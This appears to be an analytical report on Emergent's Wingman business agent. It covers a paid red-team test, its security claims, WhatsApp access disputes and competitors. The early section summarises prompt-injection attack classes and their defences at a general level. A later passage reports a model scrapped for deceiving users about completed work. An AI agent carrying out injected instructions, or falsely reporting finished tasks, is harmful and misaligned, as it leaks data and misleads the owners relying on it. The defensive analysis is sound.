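Straiker tested eight proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of an attack), using six techniques, against more than 18 connected services. Each exploit needed only one harmless-sounding request from the user to set it off. Straiker judged the attacks by what Wingman did, so repeating hostile text in the chat counted as much less serious than leaking a file or changing someone's access.

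Pidathala describes the attacks in general terms and recommends a defence against each.

| What the attacker tries to do | Why it is hard to catch | Recommended defence |
|---|---|---|
| Move data from one account to another | Each account looks trustworthy by itself | Check each transfer against what the user asked for |
| Put the instructions behind a link | The first message looks harmless | Trust the linked page no more than the message |
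| Create a recurring job | The job continues after the user has moved on | Ask before creating it, and check again each time it runs |
| Send data out through a web page | It doesn't resemble an email or a file transfer | Restrict what the agent enters on untrusted sites |
| Delete something or give an outsider access | No data has to leave the firm | Ask the user first |

Most of these defences depend on provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the overnight email, and one message tricks the model into proposing to send the customer list to an outsider. The control layer can trace the proposal to a stranger's email and check that the owner asked only for a summary, so it blocks the action and the model's mistake doesn't leak any data.

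Straiker says Emergent now tracks where content came from across links, attachments and scheduled jobs, and checks when data moves between accounts. This is more reassuring than a better-worded warning to the model would be, but the controls still depend on knowing what the user wanted. If the owner had told Wingman to "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", sending a document to an outsider might well fit the request. Emergent encourages such broad requests, which give the control layer the least information about what the user wants.

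### How much of the result is public

Emergent was advertising the test by the end of May, before Straiker had described it in any detail. Straiker's *Customer Stories* dates the first account to 26 June, and Pidathala's followed on 10 July. Straiker also mentions a companion post in which Emergent explains how it built the defences.

Straiker left out the hostile text and the technical details, which is reasonable because people are using the product. It also left out how many times it tried each attack, how often the attacks worked, and how often they worked after Emergent's repairs. Publishing those numbers would help customers a great deal, with very little benefit to attackers.

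In a marketing document about the test, Straiker says Wingman's defences "held up against each class" of attack. The document also says Emergent hardened its controls before the launch and turned "every confirmed finding" into a repeatable test. Most likely some attacks worked at first and failed after the repairs, since otherwise there would have been little to confirm or harden. Rahul Asati, an engineering leader at Emergent, comes close to acknowledging this in the document when he says the testing made the product stronger.

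Emergent dates the test to April and launched Wingman on 15 April, so it had at most two weeks before launch to fix anything Straiker found that month. Straiker tested 18 of the more than 300 connections Emergent advertises, or at most 6 percent. It doesn't name the services, but they included several of the main kinds, such as email, calendars, shared documents and code repositories.

The repeatable tests may be the most lasting benefit. An AI model can behave differently after an update, and Emergent can rerun the old attacks to see whether any work again, though this won't reveal new kinds of attack.

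Emergent paid for the work, and both companies use it in their marketing, so Emergent's description, "independently red-teamed", is a little generous. Companies normally pay for their own security tests, though, and an attack by specialists before launch is better evidence than Emergent's word alone. The test shows that Emergent took the danger seriously and fixed some faults, but the coffee-machine firm can't use it to judge how likely an attack is to succeed today.

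### Encryption, sandboxes and SOC 2

Emergent's other security claims mostly concern different dangers. It encrypts the credentials that Wingman uses, such as access tokens, with two standard methods, AES-256 when it stores them and TLS when it sends them. Anyone who copied Emergent's database or intercepted the traffic would get scrambled text. But Wingman has to decrypt a token whenever it opens the user's mailbox, so encryption doesn't stop an attacker who tricks Wingman into misusing its access.

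Emergent also says every job runs in its own isolated sandbox, which should keep faulty or hostile code away from other customers' files. Pidathala says Wingman builds on the same sandbox system as the app builder, so Emergent had some experience running it before April, but a flaw in it could affect both products. A sandbox can't stop Wingman from sending a harmful email through Gmail, because Wingman needs Gmail access for its normal work.

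In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor examines how a company protects data. Emergent has a Type I report, which covers the design of its security controls on one date. Such reports can be narrow. For example, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the design of controls for a single named platform "as of August 1, 2025".

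A Type II report also examines whether the controls worked over a period of time. Discourse, which makes forum software, has one covering the year to 31 May 2026 (Discourse, 2026). Bubble, which also sells an app builder, had its controls audited over three months (Bubble, *SOC 2 Type II*).

A Type I report is still useful because an auditor has looked at Emergent's plans and found them suitable. Emergent describes Wingman's status as "SOC 2 Type I (via Emergent)", but doesn't give the date or say which systems the auditor examined. If the auditor finished before Emergent built Wingman, the report may cover little of it. Before connecting sensitive accounts, a business should ask Emergent for the report and check its date and which systems it covers.

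Emergent also calls Wingman "GDPR aligned", referring to the European Union's privacy law, but names no auditor who has confirmed this. Its promise never to use customers' data for training is clearer, though hard for outsiders to check.

A "global kill switch" lets the user stop Wingman with one tap. This could limit the damage from a bad recurring job or a long series of wrong changes, but the user has to notice the problem first, and the switch can't recall emails already sent.

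### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose Wingman quotes the client $900 each for two coffee machines that sell for $1,900 each. The client will expect the coffee-machine firm to honour the quote, since the email came from the firm's own account. The firm would lose $2,000 in revenue if it did, and might lose the client if it refused.

Whether the firm could recover any of this from Emergent depends on the terms of service and local law. Emergent's launch post, its product page and the press release that called Wingman "secure, private" offer no compensation for the agent's mistakes. Software companies commonly limit what they owe to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, or 12 percent of the loss on the coffee machines. Anyone who wants Wingman to send quotes would benefit from checking for such a limit before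 connecting a mailbox.

Approval could also affect who takes the blame. An owner who tapped yes on the $900 quote would find it hard to argue later that Wingman had acted without permission. Each confirmation request therefore also gives Emergent some protection, even when the user barely glanced at it.

A complaint about Emergent's app builder offers a small clue to how the company handles losses. In Product Hunt's *Avoid at All Costs*, a customer says every app in one account vanished in mid-January. The customer reports contacting support on 19 January, finding a second account empty, and still having neither a refund nor the missing work by 13 February. The complaint is unverified and doesn't involve Wingman. But Emergent itself advises app-builder customers to save their projects to GitHub regularly, as "the safest way to recover from errors". The coffee-machine firm would likewise be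 wise to export its HubSpot contacts before it lets Wingman change them.

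## Can Wingman rely on WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage?

Wingman looks safest on Telegram and most at risk on WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, bars general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface except where the law requires it to allow them. Its list of exceptions includes neither India nor the United States. Emergent has not disclosed how Wingman connects to any of the three services, so it is unclear whether the ban affects Wingman.

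### Why Emergent put an agent in a chat app

Emergent argues that the biggest obstacle to using AI is that people have to change their habits. WhatsApp has more than two billion users, and many firms in India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and parts of Africa and Europe already use it to talk to staff and customers. The owner of the coffee-machine firm has nothing new to install, and will probably see a message from Wingman as quickly as one from a colleague. Chat also suits people who are away from a desk. Unify, which sells a similar assistant, suggests that users send it a photo of a receipt or whiteboard with a one-line instruction.

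A chat is less convenient for following several jobs at once. If the owner runs one Wingman agent for the calendar and another for sales, both may ask a question within a minute, and it may be unclear which question a "yes" answers. Separate threads would solve this, but not every connection supports them. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*, a guide to the rival Hermes Agent, lists threads for Telegram but not for iMessage or WhatsApp's business interface.

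The larger drawback is that another company controls the channel and can change its rules or prices. Microsoft's *Find Copilot on WhatsApp, Telegram, and more* (2025), published on 23 October, invited people to add its Copilot assistant as a WhatsApp contact. Meta had announced its ban on rival assistants eight days earlier. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that from 15 January 2026 the only assistant left on WhatsApp was Meta's own.

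### Telegram

Telegram offers an official interface for bots, which are accounts run by software. A developer creates a bot through BotFather, Telegram's tool for this, and receives a secret token that lets a program send and receive messages as the bot. A bot can't message a user first, but once the user starts a chat, it can message them at any time until they block it. Telegram doesn't charge for ordinary bot messages.

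Craft, which makes another agent, says its Telegram connection supports buttons, photos, documents and voice messages. Buttons would suit Wingman's requests for permission, because the owner could see a quote with "approve" and "reject" below it.

SetMyClaw's *How to Connect Your AI Agent to WhatsApp and Telegram*, a guide for users of the OpenClaw agent, rates Telegram as the easiest of the three services to connect and the most stable. But Telegram can shut down a bot, and it can read bot chats because it encrypts them only between each device and its own servers. Telegram is also convenient only for people who already use it, which weakens Emergent's argument in places where people do business on WhatsApp.

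### iMessage

Apple has no equivalent of Telegram's open bot interface. Its official service for companies, Messages for Business, requires Apple's approval. Developers who don't use it generally need a Mac signed in to an Apple account to pass messages between Apple's app and the agent. BlueBubbles, which Nous Research supports, is one program that does this. Emergent promises "no setup", so if Wingman works this way, Emergent or a supplier must be running the Macs.

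A developer can also pay an intermediary such as AgentPhone, which receives text messages and iMessages and forwards them to an agent. According to Chat SDK, a toolkit for connecting software to chat services, AgentPhone signs everything it forwards and attaches a five-minute time limit. That makes it hard for an attacker to forge the owner's "yes" or reuse an old one. The agent can't edit or delete messages after sending them, so if a request for permission contained the wrong price, it would have to send a correction, which the owner might miss.

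Apple doesn't charge per iMessage, but the Macs and intermediaries that relay messages cost money. iMessage encryption normally prevents Apple from reading messages in transit, but whoever runs the relay can read them. Apple can also disable an account it thinks is sending automated messages.

### WhatsApp

The official way to connect a company's software to WhatsApp is the WhatsApp for Business API. Unify uses it for an assistant that appears as a business contact. The user confirms a phone number with a six-digit code and sends the first message. The assistant can reply freely for 24 hours after the user's most recent message. After that, until the user replies, it can send only a short greeting that WhatsApp has approved in advance, such as "I have a message for you".

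This would interfere with Wingman's scheduled work. If the owner last writes to Wingman at 4 p.m. on Friday, the window closes at 4 p.m. on Saturday. At 7:30 on Monday morning, Wingman could send only the greeting, and the owner would have to answer it to get the morning briefing. A request for permission on Sunday would be delayed in the same way. On most working days the rule would make no difference, because an owner who wrote at 6 p.m. would still be inside the window at 7:30 the next morning.

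Replies also cost money. According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), all businesses have paid for each reply since 1 October, although AI assistants have separate terms. Where Meta charges an assistant, three short replies to one question incur three charges. In its busy month, the coffee-machine firm has 110 tasks and might get 88 requests for permission. If Wingman sent one message for each task and each request, at an invented price of 5 cents per message, Emergent would pay $9.90, or about half of a $20 subscription. Emergent could reduce this cost by combining messages.

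WhatsApp encrypts chats between people so that Meta can't read them, but when someone messages a company through the API, Meta's servers decrypt the message before passing it to the company's software. Meta also counts traffic from AI assistants separately, which would make it easy to single them out. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* reports that companies may share data from the API only with approved service providers under strict contracts. Emergent would need such an arrangement with whichever AI supplier processes Wingman's messages.

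The unofficial route is to link the agent to the user's own WhatsApp account, much as people link a laptop. This avoids the 24-hour rule and the fees, but it can expose all of the user's chats to the agent. SetMyClaw warns that the connection can drop. WhatsApp bans accounts for unauthorised automation, so a business could lose the number its customers use. Emergent tells people to open WhatsApp and start a conversation, which sounds more like messaging a business contact than linking an account.

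### Does Meta's ban cover Wingman?

Meta introduced the ban on 15 October 2025. An order by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), quotes the clause in full. The clause prohibits providers of AI models, "general-purpose artificial intelligence assistants" and similar technologies from using the business interface when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta decides what counts as primary "in its sole discretion".

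Companies that already had an assistant on WhatsApp could keep it there until 15 January 2026. The ban took effect immediately for everyone else. Wingman launched six months later, so unless Emergent had an earlier assistant on WhatsApp, the ban was in force before the launch.

Emergent could argue that it sells office work and that AI is only the means of doing it. Meta lets an online travel agent use software to answer customers, so it might also allow a service that moves meetings and updates sales records. Meta now says the ban covers "general-purpose AI assistants", and Wingman is mainly for business tasks.

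The argument is rather weak because Wingman would have nothing to offer without AI, whereas a travel agent would still have flights to sell. Emergent also advertises Wingman for scheduling, writing, research, sales, hiring "and more", which makes it a very general assistant. 9to5Mac reads the clause as exempting AI used for customer support but not services that use WhatsApp to give access to a general-purpose chatbot. Brazil's competition authority, CADE (2026), says the companies that complained there, Luzia and Zapia, offer "personal assistant solutions", a description that also fits Wingman.

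Meta's ban therefore probably covers Wingman, and because Meta makes the decision, Emergent would be unlikely to win a close dispute. Yet Emergent launched Wingman on WhatsApp. Meta may have approved it or not enforced the ban, or Wingman may connect to WhatsApp without using the business interface. Neither company has explained this publicly.

Meta gives these terms for AI assistants on a page it last updated on 15 October 2026:

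| Where the WhatsApp user is | Are AI assistants allowed? | Fee for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | Charged from 16 February to 12 May 2026, now free |
| The other 26 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | Yes | Charged from 11 March to 12 May 2026, now free |
| Brazil | Yes | Charged since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Yes, since 15 October 2026 | Free |
| Everywhere else, including India, the US and the UK | No | None, because the ban applies |

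The app builder's revenue is split evenly between North America, Europe and the rest of the world. If Wingman's is too, probably more than half of it comes from countries where the ban applies.

### Italy, the European Union and Brazil

Italy's AGCM acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for giving its own assistant, Meta AI, a prominent place in WhatsApp. It widened the case in November and, on 24 December, ordered Meta to suspend the ban, as AGCM's *A576* (2025) reports. WhatsApp has more than 37 million users in Italy, over half the population. AGCM feared that they would get used to the only assistant available, and that Meta alone would be able to train its AI on their conversations. A ruling at the end of a long investigation could hardly undo either effect. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to Newswav's *Italy orders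 Meta to halt WhatsApp terms blocking rival AI chatbots*. AGCM has until 31 December 2026 to finish the main case.

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025. Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee in March 2026 and offered a free month in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the free access that existed before 15 October 2025, having concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

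The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover if it disobeys. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said companies from outside Europe, which would include Emergent, can also use the free access. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, says Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The order and Meta's free access for assistants were still in place in October.

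In Brazil, CADE suspended the ban in January 2026, and its tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension on 4 March. Meta started charging assistants a week later. In April, CADE ruled that the fee broke the order because assistants had paid no fee to use WhatsApp before the ban. It also kept in place a fine of 250,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. A federal court cancelled an injunction Meta had won and found the suspension proportionate, according to Araujo and Martins (2026) in *Boletim PFE/Cade*, a bulletin from CADE's legal office.

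Meta still listed a fee for Brazil in October. The fine comes to about 91 million reais over a full year, which Meta can easily afford. The EU's much larger maximum penalty may explain why Meta dropped its fee in Europe but not in Brazil.

### Meta's defence

Meta says AI chatbots strain systems that it didn't design for them. Use may be heavy, but a fee doesn't remove the technical load, and Meta was willing to carry the traffic once assistants paid. Meta also told CADE that AI companies don't need WhatsApp to compete. Wingman partly supports this argument because it also works on Telegram and iMessage, but a business owner whose staff and customers all use WhatsApp may not want to open another app for one assistant. The Commission rejected both of Meta's arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

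Meta's complaint about price is more convincing. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Meta said the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. Since October, Meta has charged ordinary businesses for replies but not AI assistants in Europe. So if Wingman uses the business interface, being classed by Meta as an AI assistant would save Emergent money in Europe but get Wingman banned in India.

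The Commission answers that Meta competes with these assistants and could use the fee to drive them out. Meta doesn't compete with hotels or airlines in the same way. A modest fee that Meta's own assistant also had to pay might meet both concerns, but the interim order requires free access.

### If a channel closed

Emergent could move customers to another channel without rebuilding Wingman. Nous Research connects one Hermes agent to more than 20 messaging services, and Unify says its assistant has the same memory on every channel. Emergent almost certainly keeps Wingman's saved preferences and Gmail access on its servers, so customers should keep both if Wingman loses WhatsApp.

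Slack would be a natural replacement for firms that use it, since Wingman already connects to it. Emergent could make its own Wingman app, with no 24-hour rule and no charge per message, but customers would have to install something new, which Emergent set out to avoid, and Apple and Google control the app stores. Emergent could also sell agents that answer a firm's own customers on WhatsApp, since Meta still allows AI for customer support. That would be a different product, because Wingman mainly takes instructions from the owner.

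If WhatsApp cut Wingman off, users would keep their old messages but could no longer give Wingman instructions there or forward it a customer's question from another chat. Scheduled jobs might keep running with nowhere to send the results. Requests for permission would be the most urgent problem. If Wingman were waiting for a business owner to approve a quote due on Friday and lost access to WhatsApp on Thursday, the customer might never receive the quote. Setting up Telegram beforehand would give the owner another place to approve it, provided Wingman can send the request there.

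## Who competes with Wingman and with Emergent?

Wingman entered a market that OpenClaw, a free personal agent, had opened a few months earlier. By December 2026 Emergent's most dangerous competitors were much larger companies. OpenAI includes a similar agent in a $20 subscription. Anthropic, whose Claude models write the code for Emergent's app builder, is testing one for small business owners.

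### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It is open source, so anyone can download, run and change it for free. The user sends it a goal through a chat app, and it breaks the goal into steps and looks for tools to carry them out. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, it also installs tools it lacks, works around obstacles, and interrupts the user only when it needs a password or payment details.

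OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a server. According to TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?*, a background program called the Gateway receives the user's messages from WhatsApp, Telegram or another connected service and passes them to the right conversation. The agent then loads its memory files, and an AI model decides what to do. The model usually belongs to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though a user with a powerful computer can run one at home.

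OpenClaw spread through stories of what it had done for people. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, traces the first wave of attention to AJ Stuyvenberg, a developer whose agent emailed car dealers for several days and got $4,200 off the price. In late January 2026, OpenClaw passed 100,000 stars within about a week on GitHub, where developers use stars to bookmark projects they like.

Other companies soon saw a market for a version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skill. Willison (2026) wrote in mid-February about AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address and promised an easy, secure OpenClaw. Willison suspected there was no product, because visitors could only reserve a name. Even so, the idea behind Wingman was already public two months before Emergent launched it. Around the same time, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw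 to an independent foundation.

OpenClaw's security problems come from the access that makes it useful. It can read email, open files and run commands, and like any agent that reads messages from strangers, it is vulnerable to prompt injection. Its add-ons, called skills, are another security risk. Cisco's security researchers tested one written by an outsider and found that it sent data out without telling the user. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. In March, the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies and banks. An expert told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such agents "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous, a problem that no software update can entirely fix.

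OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger sandboxing, approval controls and permissions for different users. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, concludes that it can now address many earlier security concerns, "but not necessarily by default". The sandbox, for example, stays off until the user turns it on. Someone who installs OpenClaw because it has become easier to use may not know the setting exists.

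By then the excitement about OpenClaw had faded. Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that OpenClaw gained about 5,900 stars a day in February and March but 800 a week in late August, a fall of 98 percent. Its weekly downloads had peaked above 1.5 million in March and were back to their level before the craze. Hermes Agent, its open-source rival, was gaining almost 9,000 stars a week.

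The decline is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. People who starred the project in February can't star it again. Updates also normally count as downloads, and OpenClaw, which had been releasing a new version about every two days, went nearly seven weeks without one while its developers prepared 2.0. The project is still active. TechSpot counted 933 contributors to version 2.0, 569 of them new, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added full backups in October. Franzen sees the project shifting its focus from individuals to teams and companies, which would take it further from the shop owners Emergent wants.

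### Wingman and OpenClaw compared

| | Wingman | OpenClaw 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The user signs in to each account | The user installs the software, then finishes setting it up in a conversation with the agent |
| Who holds the data | Emergent and its AI supplier | The user, plus an AI supplier unless the model runs on the user's own machine |
| Cost | $1 for the first month, then probably $20 for 100 credits | The software is free, but most users pay for an AI model and some pay for a server |
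| Range of action | Services that Emergent connects to, and code in a sandbox | Almost anything the user's computer can do |
| Who fixes faults | Emergent | Volunteers repair the software, and users look after their own installations |

The last row would matter most to the coffee-machine firm from the earlier examples. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that some people upgraded smoothly, while others lost their scheduled jobs or could no longer connect to their AI model. If the firm had either problem, its 7:30 briefing would stop arriving and the owner would have to find out why. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, describe volunteers trying to keep up with the work. With Wingman, the owner could at least complain to a company, although Emergent's support has a mixed reputation.

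OpenClaw has an advantage in privacy. The firm's saved instructions and customer notes would stay in files that the owner can read, copy and delete. With a local model, no outside company would need to process them. Someone would have to keep a computer running all night, though, and a model small enough for an office machine would probably make more mistakes.

OpenClaw's costs are also hard to predict, even though it is described as free. Huxiu says Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscription allowance with OpenClaw, and that costs doubled for users who switched to paying for each request. Version 2.0 can still detect a Claude subscription during set-up, according to InfoQ, so new users might reasonably assume that the subscription covers all of their costs.

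### Which agents do the same job?

In April, SiliconANGLE described Wingman as one of several companies' responses to OpenClaw. Genspark had launched Genspark Claw as a secure alternative, Nvidia had NemoClaw, and Zencoder had released Zenflow Work. Emergent competed mainly on simplicity, with ordinary sign-in, a marketplace for extra connections and an adjustable personality.

That argument is strongest if other agents mainly serve developers and large firms. In April, this fairly described OpenClaw, which in practice required API keys and typed commands, but by December it was wrong about the most important competitors.

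OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September, along with more than 20 other products (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried Dots briefly and found his agent highly capable, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). It turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also found the office lease and checked budget documents to help complete a form for an insurance broker. Emergent advertises Wingman for the same ordinary small-business administration.

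At first, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Wingman probably costs the same after the first month. The coffee-machine firm's busy month of 110 tasks would cost about $40 to $70 in Wingman credits. With Dots the firm would pay $20, if the plan's limits allow that much work, and would also get the rest of ChatGPT.

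In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports having rarely found an agent useful before trying Dots. Setting one up took only a tap on a tab in the ChatGPT app. Dots can buy things for US subscribers if they approve. A new screen shows work in progress, so the user can stop or redirect it. OpenAI is also working on letting Dots join meetings and take notes. That would solve a problem for the coffee-machine firm, whose owner has to tell Wingman what a customer said before it can write a good follow-up email.

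The day before OpenAI launched Dots, it said it had scrapped an AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. Falsely reporting that a job is finished is among the worst faults an agent can have, since a busy owner has little reason to check.

Anthropic followed on 21 October with Duet. It sends a brief each morning, watches connected accounts during the day and asks before acting on the user's behalf. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) that it built the agent for "professionals and small business owners", which is close to how Emergent describes its own market. Duet can also make sales forecasts and build web apps, so it overlaps with both of Emergent's products.

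Duet is less of an immediate threat than Dots. Anthropic opened it by waitlist only to US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans, while most of Emergent's app-builder revenue comes from outside the US. In *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, Dotson (2026) calls it an early, experimental version that may misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent. Duet also treats personal errands as less pressing than work.

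Meta's agent, Muse, is free and made for consumers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plans to fund it by taking a share of the purchases people make through it. For a sales firm, Muse is a weaker substitute for Wingman than Dots or Duet. But Meta also owns WhatsApp, and it might prefer that people who use Wingman there use Muse instead, which gives it another reason to keep outside assistants off WhatsApp.

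Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched Devin Bots for software teams on 17 November. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, gives the example of a team that wants an Android version of its iPhone app. A Devin Bot divides the job among other agents and updates the new app as the original changes. Colleagues can reach it through Slack or iMessage, and it retains the project's context for weeks. The coffee-machine firm has no use for this, but Dots and Duet can also run coding agents, so they compete with Cognition for developers and with Emergent for other customers.

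### Lovable, Replit and Cursor

Emergent's app builder brings in most or all of the company's known revenue, so the app builder's competitors matter more to Emergent than Wingman's do. *Emergent hits $1.5bn as vibe coding mints another unicorn* (Dina, 2026) names Lovable, Replit and Cursor as Emergent's rivals.

Lovable is the closest match to Emergent because it also builds apps for people who describe them in ordinary language. Replit serves both beginners and programmers, and was much faster than Emergent in Cawley's test. A roofer who wants a quoting system might compare Emergent with either of these, but probably not with Cursor, which is mainly for people who already write code. Jha's answer to all three is that most businesses want a way to turn how they already work into software, rather than software itself.

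Companies that sell to professional developers have grown far larger than Emergent. SpaceX bought Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in August at a valuation of $60 billion, 40 times Emergent's July valuation. Cognition said in September that its annualised revenue run rate had passed $1 billion. That is more than eight times the $120 million Emergent reported on the same measure in July.

Investors also seem to pay more for each dollar of Cognition's revenue than for Emergent's. Shao gives Cognition's valuation as $48 billion, up to 48 times its September run rate, while Emergent's July investors paid 12.5 times its run rate. Cognition's faster growth could explain much of the gap. The type of customer may matter too. At Citigroup, 14,000 engineers use Devin, and a bank that has reorganised its software work around a product is less likely to leave than a shop owner on a monthly plan.

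### When the supplier is also a competitor

Emergent buys its AI models from Anthropic, mostly through AWS, and now competes with Anthropic's own agent. Shao describes the same difficulty at Cognition, where better models improve the product but also give customers less reason to buy it.

The supplier can charge less because it does not have to pay itself a profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic spends 7 cents to run the models for a piece of work and charges Emergent 12 cents. Emergent sells the work to a customer for 20 cents:

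Anthropic's profit = 12 − 7 = 5 cents

Emergent's profit before other costs = 20 − 12 = 8 cents

Anthropic could sell the same work directly to the customer for 12 cents and still make 5 cents. If Emergent matched that price, it would have nothing left to pay for hosting, staff and advertising. Anthropic would have these costs too, but it can spread them over many more customers.

Huxiu reports that Steinberger admitted it had been a mistake to tailor OpenClaw so closely to Claude, because Anthropic's restriction on subscriptions then drove away some of OpenClaw's most committed users. Emergent is probably better protected from such restrictions, since it buys capacity on business terms and doesn't rely on its customers' Claude subscriptions. But it could not move its agents off Claude quickly.

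Anthropic has good reasons not to put pressure on Emergent. It earns money on every request Emergent's customers make, including those from people who would never have signed up for Claude, and other start-ups would notice if it drove out a prominent customer. Anthropic could still take many of Emergent's users unintentionally, by making Duet good enough and including it in a subscription they already pay for.

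Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, thinks that products built on AI models will become more valuable as the models improve, because people will need better ways to direct the models and check their results. Wu also says that independence from any one AI company is an advantage, since Cognition can send routine code to cheaper models. Cognition also trains some of its own models. Emergent has less of this advantage while its production work runs on Claude.

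### Emergent's advantages

Emergent knows small businesses better than most of its rivals do. Small businesses supply most of its revenue, and it has seen what they ask for and where they get stuck. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more users, but they have to satisfy students, programmers and large companies with the same products.

In April, Wingman had a clear advantage over OpenClaw in ease of use, but its advantage over Dots is now small. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests asking an agent to build a website for a side business, make its launch video and then look for customers. That is close to what Emergent's app builder and Wingman offer together. Wingman still has the advantage of working inside WhatsApp, but only as long as Meta permits it.

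The hardest customers for a rival to win are those who run their business on software that Emergent hosts. To leave, a firm that takes bookings and payments through its app would have to move its code and customer database, then retest everything. Wingman's users can leave much more easily. To replace Wingman with Dots, the coffee-machine firm's owner would mostly need to reconnect the firm's accounts and explain the morning routine again.
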